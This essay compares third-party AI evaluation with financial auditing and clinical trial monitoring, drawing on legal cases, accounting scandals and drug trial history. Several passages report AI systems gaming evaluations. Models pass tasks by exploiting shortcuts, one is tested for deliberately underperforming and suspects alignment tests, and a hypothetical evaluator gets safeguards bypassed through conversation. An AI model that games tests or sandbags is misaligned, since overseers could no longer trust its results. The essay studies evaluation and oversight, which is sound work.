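A company's managers write its financial statements, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under a named set of accounting rules. An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The opinion does not cover whether the company is well run or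 its shares are worth buying.

Auditors choose an opinion based on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects. The last column shows how an AI evaluator might use the same four categories.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | An invented AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (clean) | It has enough evidence and found no material error | "The developer's claim that its safeguards stop these 40 attacks is accurate" |
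| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material but affects only part of the accounts | "The claim is accurate, except that we could not test three of the attacks" |
| Adverse | Material errors run through the accounts | "The claim is wrong. Most of the attacks work" |
| Disclaimer | It could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | "We had two days and could not run most of the attacks, so we have no opinion" |

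A disclaimer is more useful than silence, because the auditor tells readers that it could not reach a conclusion and explains why. METR's statement in 2024 that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude was in effect a late disclaimer.

### Why companies want a clean opinion

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file audited accounts every year. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally rejects accounts if the auditor gives an adverse opinion, disclaims an opinion, or qualifies it because of the accounting or missing evidence. Banks often make a clean opinion a condition of a loan, so a company that fails to get one may have to repay early. Most companies would rather correct a figure than face these consequences. Auditors therefore have most of their influence before they sign, in private arguments about particular numbers.

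This influence falls short of a veto, because a company without a clean opinion can still make and sell its products and look for another auditor. But a listed American company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the old auditor from the previous two years. The old auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer that loses an evaluator over a disputed finding has no comparable duty, and may be able to keep the departure secret.

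An AI evaluator's refusal has less force than an auditor's because little depends on the evaluator's approval. Customers could change that without a new law. If large hospitals bought only models with a favourable conclusion from a qualified evaluator, a developer would have to take a refusal seriously.

### Who can sue over a bad opinion

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies for Stern to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the balance sheet when it lent Stern money. It lost the money and sued the auditors.

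In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the auditors were not liable to Ultramares for ordinary carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he gave no such protection to auditors who certify something they do not honestly believe, or who claim knowledge they do not have. The court ordered a new trial on whether Touche had committed fraud.

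In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities sought an auditor's working papers on the oil company Amerada Hess. The auditor argued that companies would be less candid if the government could read such papers. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. It contrasted auditors with lawyers, who are loyal to their clients, and held that an auditor has a "public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". The decision gave investors no new right to sue, but it is a good argument against the view that an evaluator owes a developer a lawyer's loyalty.

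In Britain, the investment company Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Caparo alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had really lost more than £400,000. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a group could supervise the directors, not so that investors could choose shares. An auditor would owe an investor a duty only if it knew that its statement would reach that investor, or a group they belonged to, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that they would probably rely on it.

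*Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) followed the bankruptcy of Osborne Computer, whose investors had relied on Arthur Young's clean audit opinions. California's Supreme Court let only the client sue an auditor for ordinary negligence. Others could still sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor knew they would rely on its opinion in a particular transaction, and a wider group could sue for fraud. The court reasoned that the client controls its own accounts, that an auditor could pay far more than its share of the fault, and that sophisticated investors can commission their own checks.

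By analogy, the hospital would probably struggle to sue an evaluator that was merely careless, unless the evaluator knew that the developer would use its report to sell the model to hospitals. The hospital would have a better case against the endorsing evaluator, which did not believe its own praise.

All four cases concerned financial loss, and courts have been more willing to recognize claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured in it. A patient hurt when the hospital's computers failed could cite both decisions. But the evaluator could reply that a criminal's attack came between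 its report and the injury, and that it had never certified the model.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Fear of lawsuits did not stop Arthur Andersen from giving clean opinions to Enron, an American energy company that used partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. More than half of this money was for services Enron's managers could have bought elsewhere if the audit had annoyed them.

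In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. A record of the meeting shows that they knew Enron's accounting was aggressive and thought Andersen's fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. The partners in charge of the audit overruled some of his objections, and after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

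Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a rule limiting each client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees would not have helped. The partners in Houston depended on Enron much more than the firm did. An AI evaluator should therefore also check how much each of its teams depends on one developer, especially if a team spends most of the year inside that developer's company.

In November 2001, Enron cut the profits it had reported for past years by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury wrong instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. That left four large accounting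 firms instead of five, and regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another. Regulators would face the same problem with AI evaluators, because shutting down a bad one could leave nobody to do its tests.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main reforms for auditors and the companies they audit were:

- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
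- An auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.
- The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies.

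The personal certification would be easy to copy in AI. An evaluator could ask a named executive to sign the exact safety claim it will examine. The executive would then be responsible for the claim and the evaluator for its opinion of the claim.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and can read their working papers. In 46% of the audits it examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. It picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the figures overstate how common the problem is. A poorly supported opinion may also still be correct. But without inspections, outsiders would hardly know the problem existed, and nobody has comparable figures for AI evaluations.

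### Wirecard and EY

Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to the German payments company Wirecard, but the European Union had adopted similar rules on consulting, rotation and public oversight. EY, one of the four remaining large firms, gave Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade. When journalists questioned its business, Wirecard could point to its audited accounts. In 2019 the German financial regulator temporarily banned bets against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against reporters from the *Financial Times*.

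In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks existed. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency a week after the refusal. EY had no power to close the company, but once it withheld its opinion, lenders and investors would no longer support Wirecard. The episode also shows how much harm EY's earlier clean opinions had done.

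The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not get confirmation directly from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Asking a bank how much money a customer has is one of the most basic checks in auditing. EY blamed an elaborate fraud and argued that even a very thorough audit may not uncover one, which is true in general but a poor defence of this audit.

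Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 over its audits of Wirecard and barred it from taking on new audits of major companies for two years. Parliament had already raised the limit on what a negligent auditor could owe a listed client from €4 million to €16 million, and removed it for gross negligence. Even the higher limit is less than 1% of the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard's accounts. In February 2025 a Bavarian court excluded the claims against EY from a mass proceeding brought by investors. At the start of 2026, more than five years after Wirecard collapsed, investors were still trying to recover money from EY.

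### The expectation gap

Auditors must plan their work to have a good chance of catching any fraud large enough to make the accounts materially wrong, but they can miss it because they check samples and people who commit fraud forge documents. A 2024 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which covered almost 2,000 cases of fraud by companies' own staff, found that external auditors were the first to detect only 3% of them, while tips accounted for 43%. Many of these frauds were too small to matter to an auditor, so the 3% is not a failure rate. But many people think an audit is a search for fraud, and most readers of a clean opinion would probably expect a higher figure.

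The accounting researcher Brenda Porter separated three causes of this expectation gap in a 1993 study based on a survey in New Zealand. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to reasonable expectations that professional standards did not yet require auditors to meet, and 16% to auditors failing to do what the standards already required. The percentages may not hold in other countries, but separating the causes is useful because they have different remedies.

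In the hospital case, a clear report could correct the unreasonable belief that a two-week test will find every weakness. But the hospital can reasonably expect someone to test the developer's repair against similar attacks. If no standard requires this, explaining the gap to the hospital is not enough, and the standards should change. If the evaluator received records of earlier attacks and never opened them, it did its job badly. An evaluator that blames all three problems on the public's misunderstanding is making the same excuse as EY.

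### METR's qualified opinion on Anthropic

An auditor needs a definite claim to give an opinion on, and few AI developers provide one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) came closer than most. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) makes eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

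Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In an auditor's terms, the review contains several opinions:

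| Question | METR's answer | Closest audit opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Was the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low in July 2026? | Probably, mainly because the models were not capable enough | Qualified |
| Did Anthropic's evidence confidently rule out misalignment? | No, it was far from adequate | Adverse |
| Would Anthropic's methods have detected a higher risk? | METR was not confident that they would | Disclaimer |

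"Qualified" fairly describes the review as a whole, because METR accepts the main conclusion with serious reservations. But a financial auditor may give a qualified opinion only if the problem affects a limited part of the accounts. METR's reservations affect most of the reasons for trusting the models, so an auditor in its position might have disclaimed an opinion. METR's approach seems better here, because people deciding what to do about AI need experts' best guesses even when the evidence is poor, as long as the experts make clear that they are guessing.

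METR's reason for agreeing is as important as its agreement. If the risk is low because models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, it may rise as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's November assessment suggests that models were improving quickly. Someone who remembered only that METR had called the risk low might keep believing it long after the reason had stopped being true.

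Jurkovic and colleagues also explain that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. The reviewers disclosed that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is much more useful than saying only that they had seen confidential evidence, because readers learn which way to adjust their opinion.

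Anthropic could instead have written in a system card that METR had reviewed its risk assessment and agreed that the risk was low. This would have been true, but readers would not have learned why METR agreed, how little it had examined or how poor it thought the evidence was. They would have learned even less from a card that mentioned only "external experts". Neither version would have helped a hospital, because METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, not whether a persistent user could talk a model into helping with an attack.

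An evaluator can tie its opinion to a specific version of a report, as METR did in earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It promised another review if changes in the final public version materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) did much the same in May. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the 13 months to November 2026, whereas a financial auditor usually gives one full opinion a year.

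### Where the comparison with auditing fails

Auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed rules that the company did not write, but AI evaluators have no equivalent rules. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that developers' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. If an evaluator only checks whether such a claim is true, the developer can pass by claiming very little. Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for evidence to test them.

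Readers of a financial audit almost never see the evidence behind it. They rely on the auditor's licence, the threat of lawsuits and, in America, inspectors who can read the working papers. Readers of an AI evaluation have much less protection, so they need to see more of the evidence. Publishing it would let outside scientists reach their own conclusions and, as Cotra points out, would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent. Publication has practical limits. METR published its methods for investigating an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but not the prompts or code it used.

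Redaction also differs from a scope limitation, which is the auditors' term for when the company or circumstances keep them from getting evidence they need. In November METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, so the redactions limited METR's readers more than METR. Anthropic's cancellation of the planned check on its computing power was a scope limitation. An evaluator should report both redactions and scope limitations, but only evidence it could not get should make it less confident in its conclusion.

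Listed companies must be audited, while most outside testing of AI is still voluntary. Illinois will not require annual AI audits until 2028. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge gives an evaluator some leverage, but a developer that breaks one does not face the penalties that a company faces for failing to file its accounts.

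Courts have also not built up a body of decisions on AI evaluators like the one on auditors that began with *Ultramares*. Evaluators can't be sure who may sue them, so they may avoid risky work or write so many caveats that nobody can tell what they found. They can reduce this uncertainty by stating whom a report is for and which decision it is meant to inform, since courts in cases like *Caparo* considered both. Stating this would not remove their moral responsibility to others they know will read the report.

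Financial accounts mostly describe a year that has ended, but an opinion on an AI model is usually partly a forecast of how people will use the model and how it will behave in untested situations. Evaluators should therefore be more cautious than auditors about how long their opinions will remain valid, even when they are just as confident in their results.

### How to word a conclusion

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state what kind of claim they are testing. They might be estimating the most a model can do, comparing models under the same conditions, or checking whether safeguards withstand an attack. A test designed for one purpose can easily mislead people about another. For example, a fair comparison may use the same simple tools for every model, and so underestimate what each could do with better ones.

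What a result means also depends on the effort behind it. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million should therefore say that the model could do at least this much. For safeguards, it should also report the cost of a successful attack. An attack that works only once in 50 tries would still cost a criminal only about $100 per success, on average, if each try costs $2.

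Evaluators should also explain how they checked that a score means what it seems to mean. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release. An honest conclusion has to include both that the model still answered correctly and that, in 52% of cases, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

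OpenAI does not try to settle how evaluators should test for misalignment. Evaluators who test for it should be especially careful to describe their method as well as their result.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also warn against "abstraction errors", in which people test one part of a system and draw conclusions about the whole. The best protection is to state the main limitations next to the finding, since people who quote a report will usually copy its conclusion and leave out the appendix.

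In the hospital case, the evaluator could have published something like this on the day of the release:

> We tested version 3.1 of the model from March 2 to March 13, 2026. The developer claimed that its safeguards stopped users from obtaining working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. This was false. We obtained such instructions through ordinary conversation in 7 of 20 attempts. The developer has since blocked the method we used and released version 3.2, which we have not tested, and we have no opinion on whether similar methods work on it. Four people worked on the test for ten days. They could use the model as a customer would and read its reasoning, but could not retrain it or inspect its safeguards. They tested only conversations in English. We are highly confident that the weakness in version 3.1 was real, because two testers found it separately and a hospital security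 engineer checked the instructions. We are not confident that it was the only one. In a trial on another model, our methods found 6 of 20 weaknesses we had planted. This report describes what we knew on March 20, 2026. It does not apply to any version after 3.2, or to version 3.2 after June 20 or after any change to its safeguards, whichever comes first. Our work does not support a claim that either version is safe to connect to hospital systems, and it is not an endorsement of the release. The developer checked this conclusion for factual errors and removed nothing. It has agreed to quote the conclusion only in full.

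## Recommending a halt: drug trial monitors

The experts who monitor drug trials give their opinion while patients are still taking the drug, whereas a financial auditor usually gives one on something a company has already done. The monitors sometimes recommend stopping the trial immediately. The company running it can overrule them, just as a developer can overrule an AI evaluator.

In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug and who is getting a placebo or an older treatment. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, does not look at each group's results either. This blinding keeps people's hopes from affecting the results, but it also means that a drug could be killing patients without anyone in charge noticing. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians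 who see each group's results as they accumulate. The board recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such boards in 1967 because they thought the people who had designed a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration meant to replace its 2006 guidance, strongly recommends a board when participants risk death or serious illness. US rules require one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent.

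The draft leaves the final decision about stopping to the sponsor. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls the board's role "purely advisory" and places ultimate responsibility for the trial on the sponsor and the investigators (the doctors who carry it out). But a board is still responsible for its own recommendation, as an evaluator is for its report.

### Charters and closed sessions

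Under the FDA's draft, a board's work goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor and the board agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It covers who the members are, how the sponsor checks them for conflicts of interest, what data they will see, what they may recommend and when they should consider stopping.
2. At each meeting, the board first holds an open session. The sponsor can attend and discuss matters such as recruitment and how many patients have dropped out.
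3. The sponsor then leaves. In the closed session, a statistician who has no part in running the trial shows the board the results for each group.
4. The board sends the sponsor its recommendation. If it wants a change, it gives its reasons and as little of the data as the sponsor needs to decide.
5. The sponsor decides what to do.

The closed session makes it harder for the sponsor to argue with the board about the results, because the sponsor has not seen them. Not every sponsor has accepted closed sessions. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) describes how an NIH institute refused to let the board of the Women's Health Initiative, a large study of hormone therapy, meet without the institute's staff. The institute also pressed the board at times about what to recommend. Although it later allowed private sessions, the episode suggests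 that public funding does not guarantee the board's independence.

The board normally reports to the sponsor, which informs the other parties. If the board finds that serious harm is more common among patients taking the drug, the sponsor has to investigate. If the sponsor concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused unexpected serious harm, it must tell the FDA and the investigators. It must also tell the FDA promptly if it stops a trial over safety. The sponsor or the investigators pass significant news to the ethics committees that approved the trial, which can withdraw their approval.

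A sponsor could abuse this arrangement by deciding that the harm was a coincidence. The FDA's draft includes two partial remedies. Sponsors are asked to report every safety recommendation, even if the harm was not serious. The FDA may also request the board's records after the trial, including the minutes of closed sessions, so a sponsor that concealed a warning would risk discovery.

### How strong the evidence must be

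Statisticians often measure the difference between two groups with a number called *z*. The further *z* is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. If researchers analyse a trial once, at the end, they conventionally look for a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction. A useless drug will produce a result that extreme 5% of the time. But if a board checks the results five times and stops the trial whenever *z* passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of stopping a trial of a useless drug for this reason is about 14%.

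In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that keeps the total chance at 5% by demanding much more at the early looks. With five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look *k* is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups and will end after 200 deaths, with a look after every 40. When deaths are fairly rare, *z* is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all the deaths so far. The board would then need these results to stop for benefit:

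| Look | Deaths so far | *z* needed | Chance of this at one look if the drug does nothing | Smallest difference that is enough (placebo v drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 35 v 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 55 v 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 75 v 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 95 v 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 115 v 85 |

The drug needs the same lead, 30 fewer deaths, at every look. That lead is overwhelming evidence when there have been 40 deaths in total, but fairly modest evidence when there have been 200. The early looks make the final test only slightly harder to pass, raising its threshold from 1.96 to 2.04.

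Monitors have other reasons besides repeated looks to demand strong evidence early. Results based on few deaths vary widely, so a drug that looks wonderful after 40 deaths may look ordinary after 200. Stopping also ends the search for side effects that take years to appear, and doctors may not find a short trial convincing enough to change what they prescribe. But patients in the placebo group may die while the board waits. Ellenberg imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other, which everyone would condemn for going on so long. The O'Brien-Fleming rule would almost certainly have stopped such a trial at the first look.

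Boards usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because participants may die if a board wrongly continues, while the world may lose a useful drug or wait longer for it if the board wrongly stops. The FDA allows for exceptions, such as when a drug seems to be working and a board may want a more precise estimate of a possible harm before weighing it against the benefit.

Ellenberg treats stopping rules as guidelines that a board may depart from when something unexpected happens, such as a new side effect. But she thinks a board should not ignore a threshold just because its members doubt that the drug works as well as the results suggest. Members that sceptical should have asked for a stricter threshold at the start.

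### The monitors of the Vioxx trial

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began VIGOR, a trial of its painkiller Vioxx with more than 8,000 participants. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller that was harder on the stomach. According to *Timeline* (2007), NPR's history of the drug, the trial's monitoring board learned that 79 patients taking Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems by November 1, compared with 41 taking naproxen. The minutes recorded the trend as "disconcerting" but the numbers as small. The board voted to continue the trial. In December, when the risk was still twice as high with Vioxx, it voted to continue again and told Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems before the trial ended.

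By the rough formula above, 79 against 41 gives a *z* of about 3.5. That would pass the O'Brien-Fleming threshold for benefit at every look except the first, and boards usually set a lower threshold for harm. The comparison is not quite fair, because a board checks many possible side effects and some will look alarming by chance. But heart problems and deaths are among the first things a board should worry about, and this board evidently had no agreed plan for judging them, since it had to ask for one.

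The board later explained that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. This doubt was scientifically reasonable, but it was a weaker reason for not telling patients, because on either explanation those taking Vioxx were doing worse than they would have on naproxen. A board in this position can recommend telling participants about a new risk and asking whether they still want to take part.

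The board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, pushed for the early analysis, but Merck wanted to wait for results from other trials. He and Merck agreed to count heart problems reported by February 10, 2000, at least a month before the last patient finished. Three heart attacks among Vioxx patients came too late to count, so the results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November included only 17 of the 20. The journal's editors later objected that Merck had kept counting stomach problems, where Vioxx did better, for another month. The trial's researchers replied that they had followed appropriate principles.

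On February 7, Weinblatt disclosed that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. On February 15, he agreed to advise Merck on Vioxx for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. He denied any conflict of interest and said that the board had already finished its work, though some patients were still taking the trial pills when he signed the contract. Ellenberg points out that nobody can prove whether such ties affected a member's judgement, and Weinblatt did press Merck for an analysis it did not want. But under the FDA's draft, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond their pay for serving on the board, which would now rule out both the shares and the contract.

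Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then, and a study in the *Lancet* estimated that 88,000 of them had heart attacks because of it and 38,000 of those died. The board does not bear all the blame, because the FDA had the power to act and was slow to use it. The FDA had approved Vioxx before the VIGOR results came out, and it published them in full in February 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal.

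Merck ran another Vioxx trial, protocol 078, with no board. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck told the FDA in July 2001 of 29 deaths among 1,067 patients taking Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 taking a placebo. Merck counted the deaths in a way that made the difference look smaller, and it was slow to share other analyses that showed a greater risk. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that Psaty and Kronmal thought a board would have stopped the trial early. They added that the FDA depends on sponsors and boards to warn it of harm. Even a board with bad conflicts of interest might have been better than none, because somebody outside Merck would have seen the numbers.

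### The rebuke to AstraZeneca

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in its American trial. The figure came from 141 cases of illness among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. The trial's monitoring board had seen more recent data. That night it told AstraZeneca and the government agencies involved that the company might have used outdated information. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the complaint public after midnight, in a statement that WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called unusual.

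The board thought the true figure was between 69% and 74% and accused AstraZeneca of misleading the public, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), which cited a letter obtained by the *New York Times*. If 100 people would have fallen ill without a vaccine, 21 still would with one that is 79% effective, and 31 with one that is 69% effective, which is nearly 50% more.

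AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a pre-planned analysis of data up to February 17, and that a preliminary look at later data was consistent with it (HCPLive, *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim*, 2021). Later that week, the company published an updated figure of 76%, which was lower than it had first announced but higher than the board's range. The public dispute may have made some people wary of a vaccine that worked well.

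Still, the episode is encouraging for advisers without a veto. The board corrected the public record within a day because it had newer data than the company had announced and because a government institute was willing to publish its concerns. But an AI evaluator that reads a misleading system card on release day usually has no such institute to publish its concerns, and may need the developer's permission to say anything.

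### Sponsors that overruled or pre-empted their boards

In February 2017, a monitoring board recommended stopping a trial of a kidney cancer therapy made by Argos Therapeutics. The 462 patients had received standard treatment, either alone or with Argos's therapy. Median survival was 27.7 months with the therapy and 32.4 months without it, and the result had passed a boundary for futility, meaning the trial was very unlikely to succeed. BioWorld reported that Argos continued the trial anyway, arguing that treatments like this one can take a long time to show a benefit and that more than half the patients were still alive.

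Argos had a better case than most companies that reject such advice. Patients had tolerated the therapy well, as CURE noted, so the board's concern was that it did not work. Continuing could still waste patients' time and give them false hope. Argos also had a strong financial motive to continue, since its shares had lost more than 90% of their value after the recommendation. But it announced the board's advice and its own reasons for rejecting that advice, so patients, doctors and investors could judge for themselves.

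Orexigen, which made the obesity drug Contrave, behaved much worse. To get the drug approved, it had to show in a trial called LIGHT that Contrave did not cause too many heart attacks, strokes and similar events. At the first look at the data, a quarter of the way through, there had been 35 events among patients taking Contrave and 59 among those taking a placebo. That was enough to win approval, but NEJM (2015), a post on the journal's blog, reported that Orexigen had circulated the confidential figures widely. AJMC reports that the company signed a nondisclosure agreement with the monitors but later argued that it had a more pressing duty to investors to secure a patent on the drug's possible benefit to the heart.

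In March 2015 Orexigen published the result, a 41% reduction in events, in patent and securities filings. Fleming, whose name is on the stopping rule, chaired the trial's monitoring board. By the rough formula, the *z* was about 2.5, but his rule would have required about 4 at the first of four looks. The next look showed why the early threshold is so high. BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015) reports 90 events with Contrave and 102 with the placebo halfway through the trial. So between the two looks, patients taking Contrave had more events than those taking the placebo, 55 against 43.

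According to the law firm Goodwin, Orexigen refused to authorise a press release about the newer results. The trial's academic leaders published them in May. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that they also ended the trial, because its chairman thought patients and doctors who had heard about the 41% reduction would no longer accept a placebo. Orexigen never had to overrule its board, because publishing the early figures had already ruined the trial. The FDA settled part of the dispute by requiring a new trial, having lost confidence in this one after the earlier leak, according to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*.

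Sponsors can also overrule a board that wants a trial to continue. In October 2002 Britain's Medical Research Council closed a trial of hormone therapy that its monitors wanted to continue, according to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*. The council had reason to be cautious, because the Women's Health Initiative had just stopped a similar trial over its risks. A sponsor seems to need much less justification for overruling its board to protect participants than for overruling it to keep exposing them to a danger.

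### Liability and indemnity

Monitors worry that injured patients will sue them, although such suits are rare. *The child and adolescent psychiatry trials network (CAPTN)*, a 2009 account of setting up a group of trials at Duke University, reported no known case of one succeeding. Duke's insurance generally covered board members who worked there but not the more independent outside members, who were supposed to make up most of the board. Ellenberg had heard of cases against monitors, but they had ended in confidential settlements, so other monitors could learn little from them.

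Companies often promise to indemnify their monitors, which means paying the monitors' legal costs and any damages. Ellenberg doubts this is the best solution, because the company's lawyers will put the company first. If a patient sues over a trial that continued too long, the company may want to blame the monitors. She would prefer monitors to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees, but insurers know too little about the risk to price it easily. Some NIH institutes arrange insurance for their monitoring boards through contractors.

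An AI evaluator that accepts an indemnity from a developer should ask for the right to choose its own lawyer. The indemnity should exclude lies, but it should cover a recommendation to delay as fully as one to proceed, because unequal coverage would give the evaluator a financial reason to agree with the developer.

### What an AI evaluator could get by contract

Drug trial monitors have several advantages over AI evaluators, even though neither has a veto. An evaluator could negotiate for some of these advantages in its contract, but a developer can refuse to sign, and only law could extend them to all evaluators.

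| What monitors have | What a contract could provide | What would need law |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds agreed in advance | A dated threshold, and a promise to explain any decision to ignore it | Minimum thresholds for every developer, and penalties for ignoring them |
| Results that the sponsor has not seen | Secret test questions, and records of misuse after release | Access that the developer cannot withdraw |
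| A regulator that hears about serious harm | Permission to warn a named authority | A duty on the developer to report the warning, and an authority with the power to act on it |
| Some protection from lawsuits | An indemnity, or a fee that covers insurance | Protection from suits by outsiders over honest recommendations |

Agreeing on a threshold before testing would probably help most for the least money. In the hospital case, the evaluator and developer could have agreed that the evaluator would recommend a delay if more than one attempt in 20 produced working instructions for an attack. They could have applied the same limit to similar methods after any repair. When seven attempts in 20 succeeded, the developer could still have released the model, but it would have had to explain why it was ignoring a limit it had recently thought reasonable. Developers set the thresholds in their safety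 frameworks themselves and can revise them.

Thresholds are harder to set for AI than for drugs. The number of deaths in a trial doesn't depend on who counts them, but an AI evaluator chooses which attacks to try, and the developer can call them unrealistic. A developer could also treat a result just below the threshold as permission to release. The evaluator should therefore keep the right to recommend a delay for reasons nobody foresaw, as a monitoring board does.

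The contract should also limit the number of times a developer can resubmit a model, or require the evaluator to judge the last result together with the earlier failures. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time, and the developer makes small changes after each failure and submits it again. If the changes do not make the model safer and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

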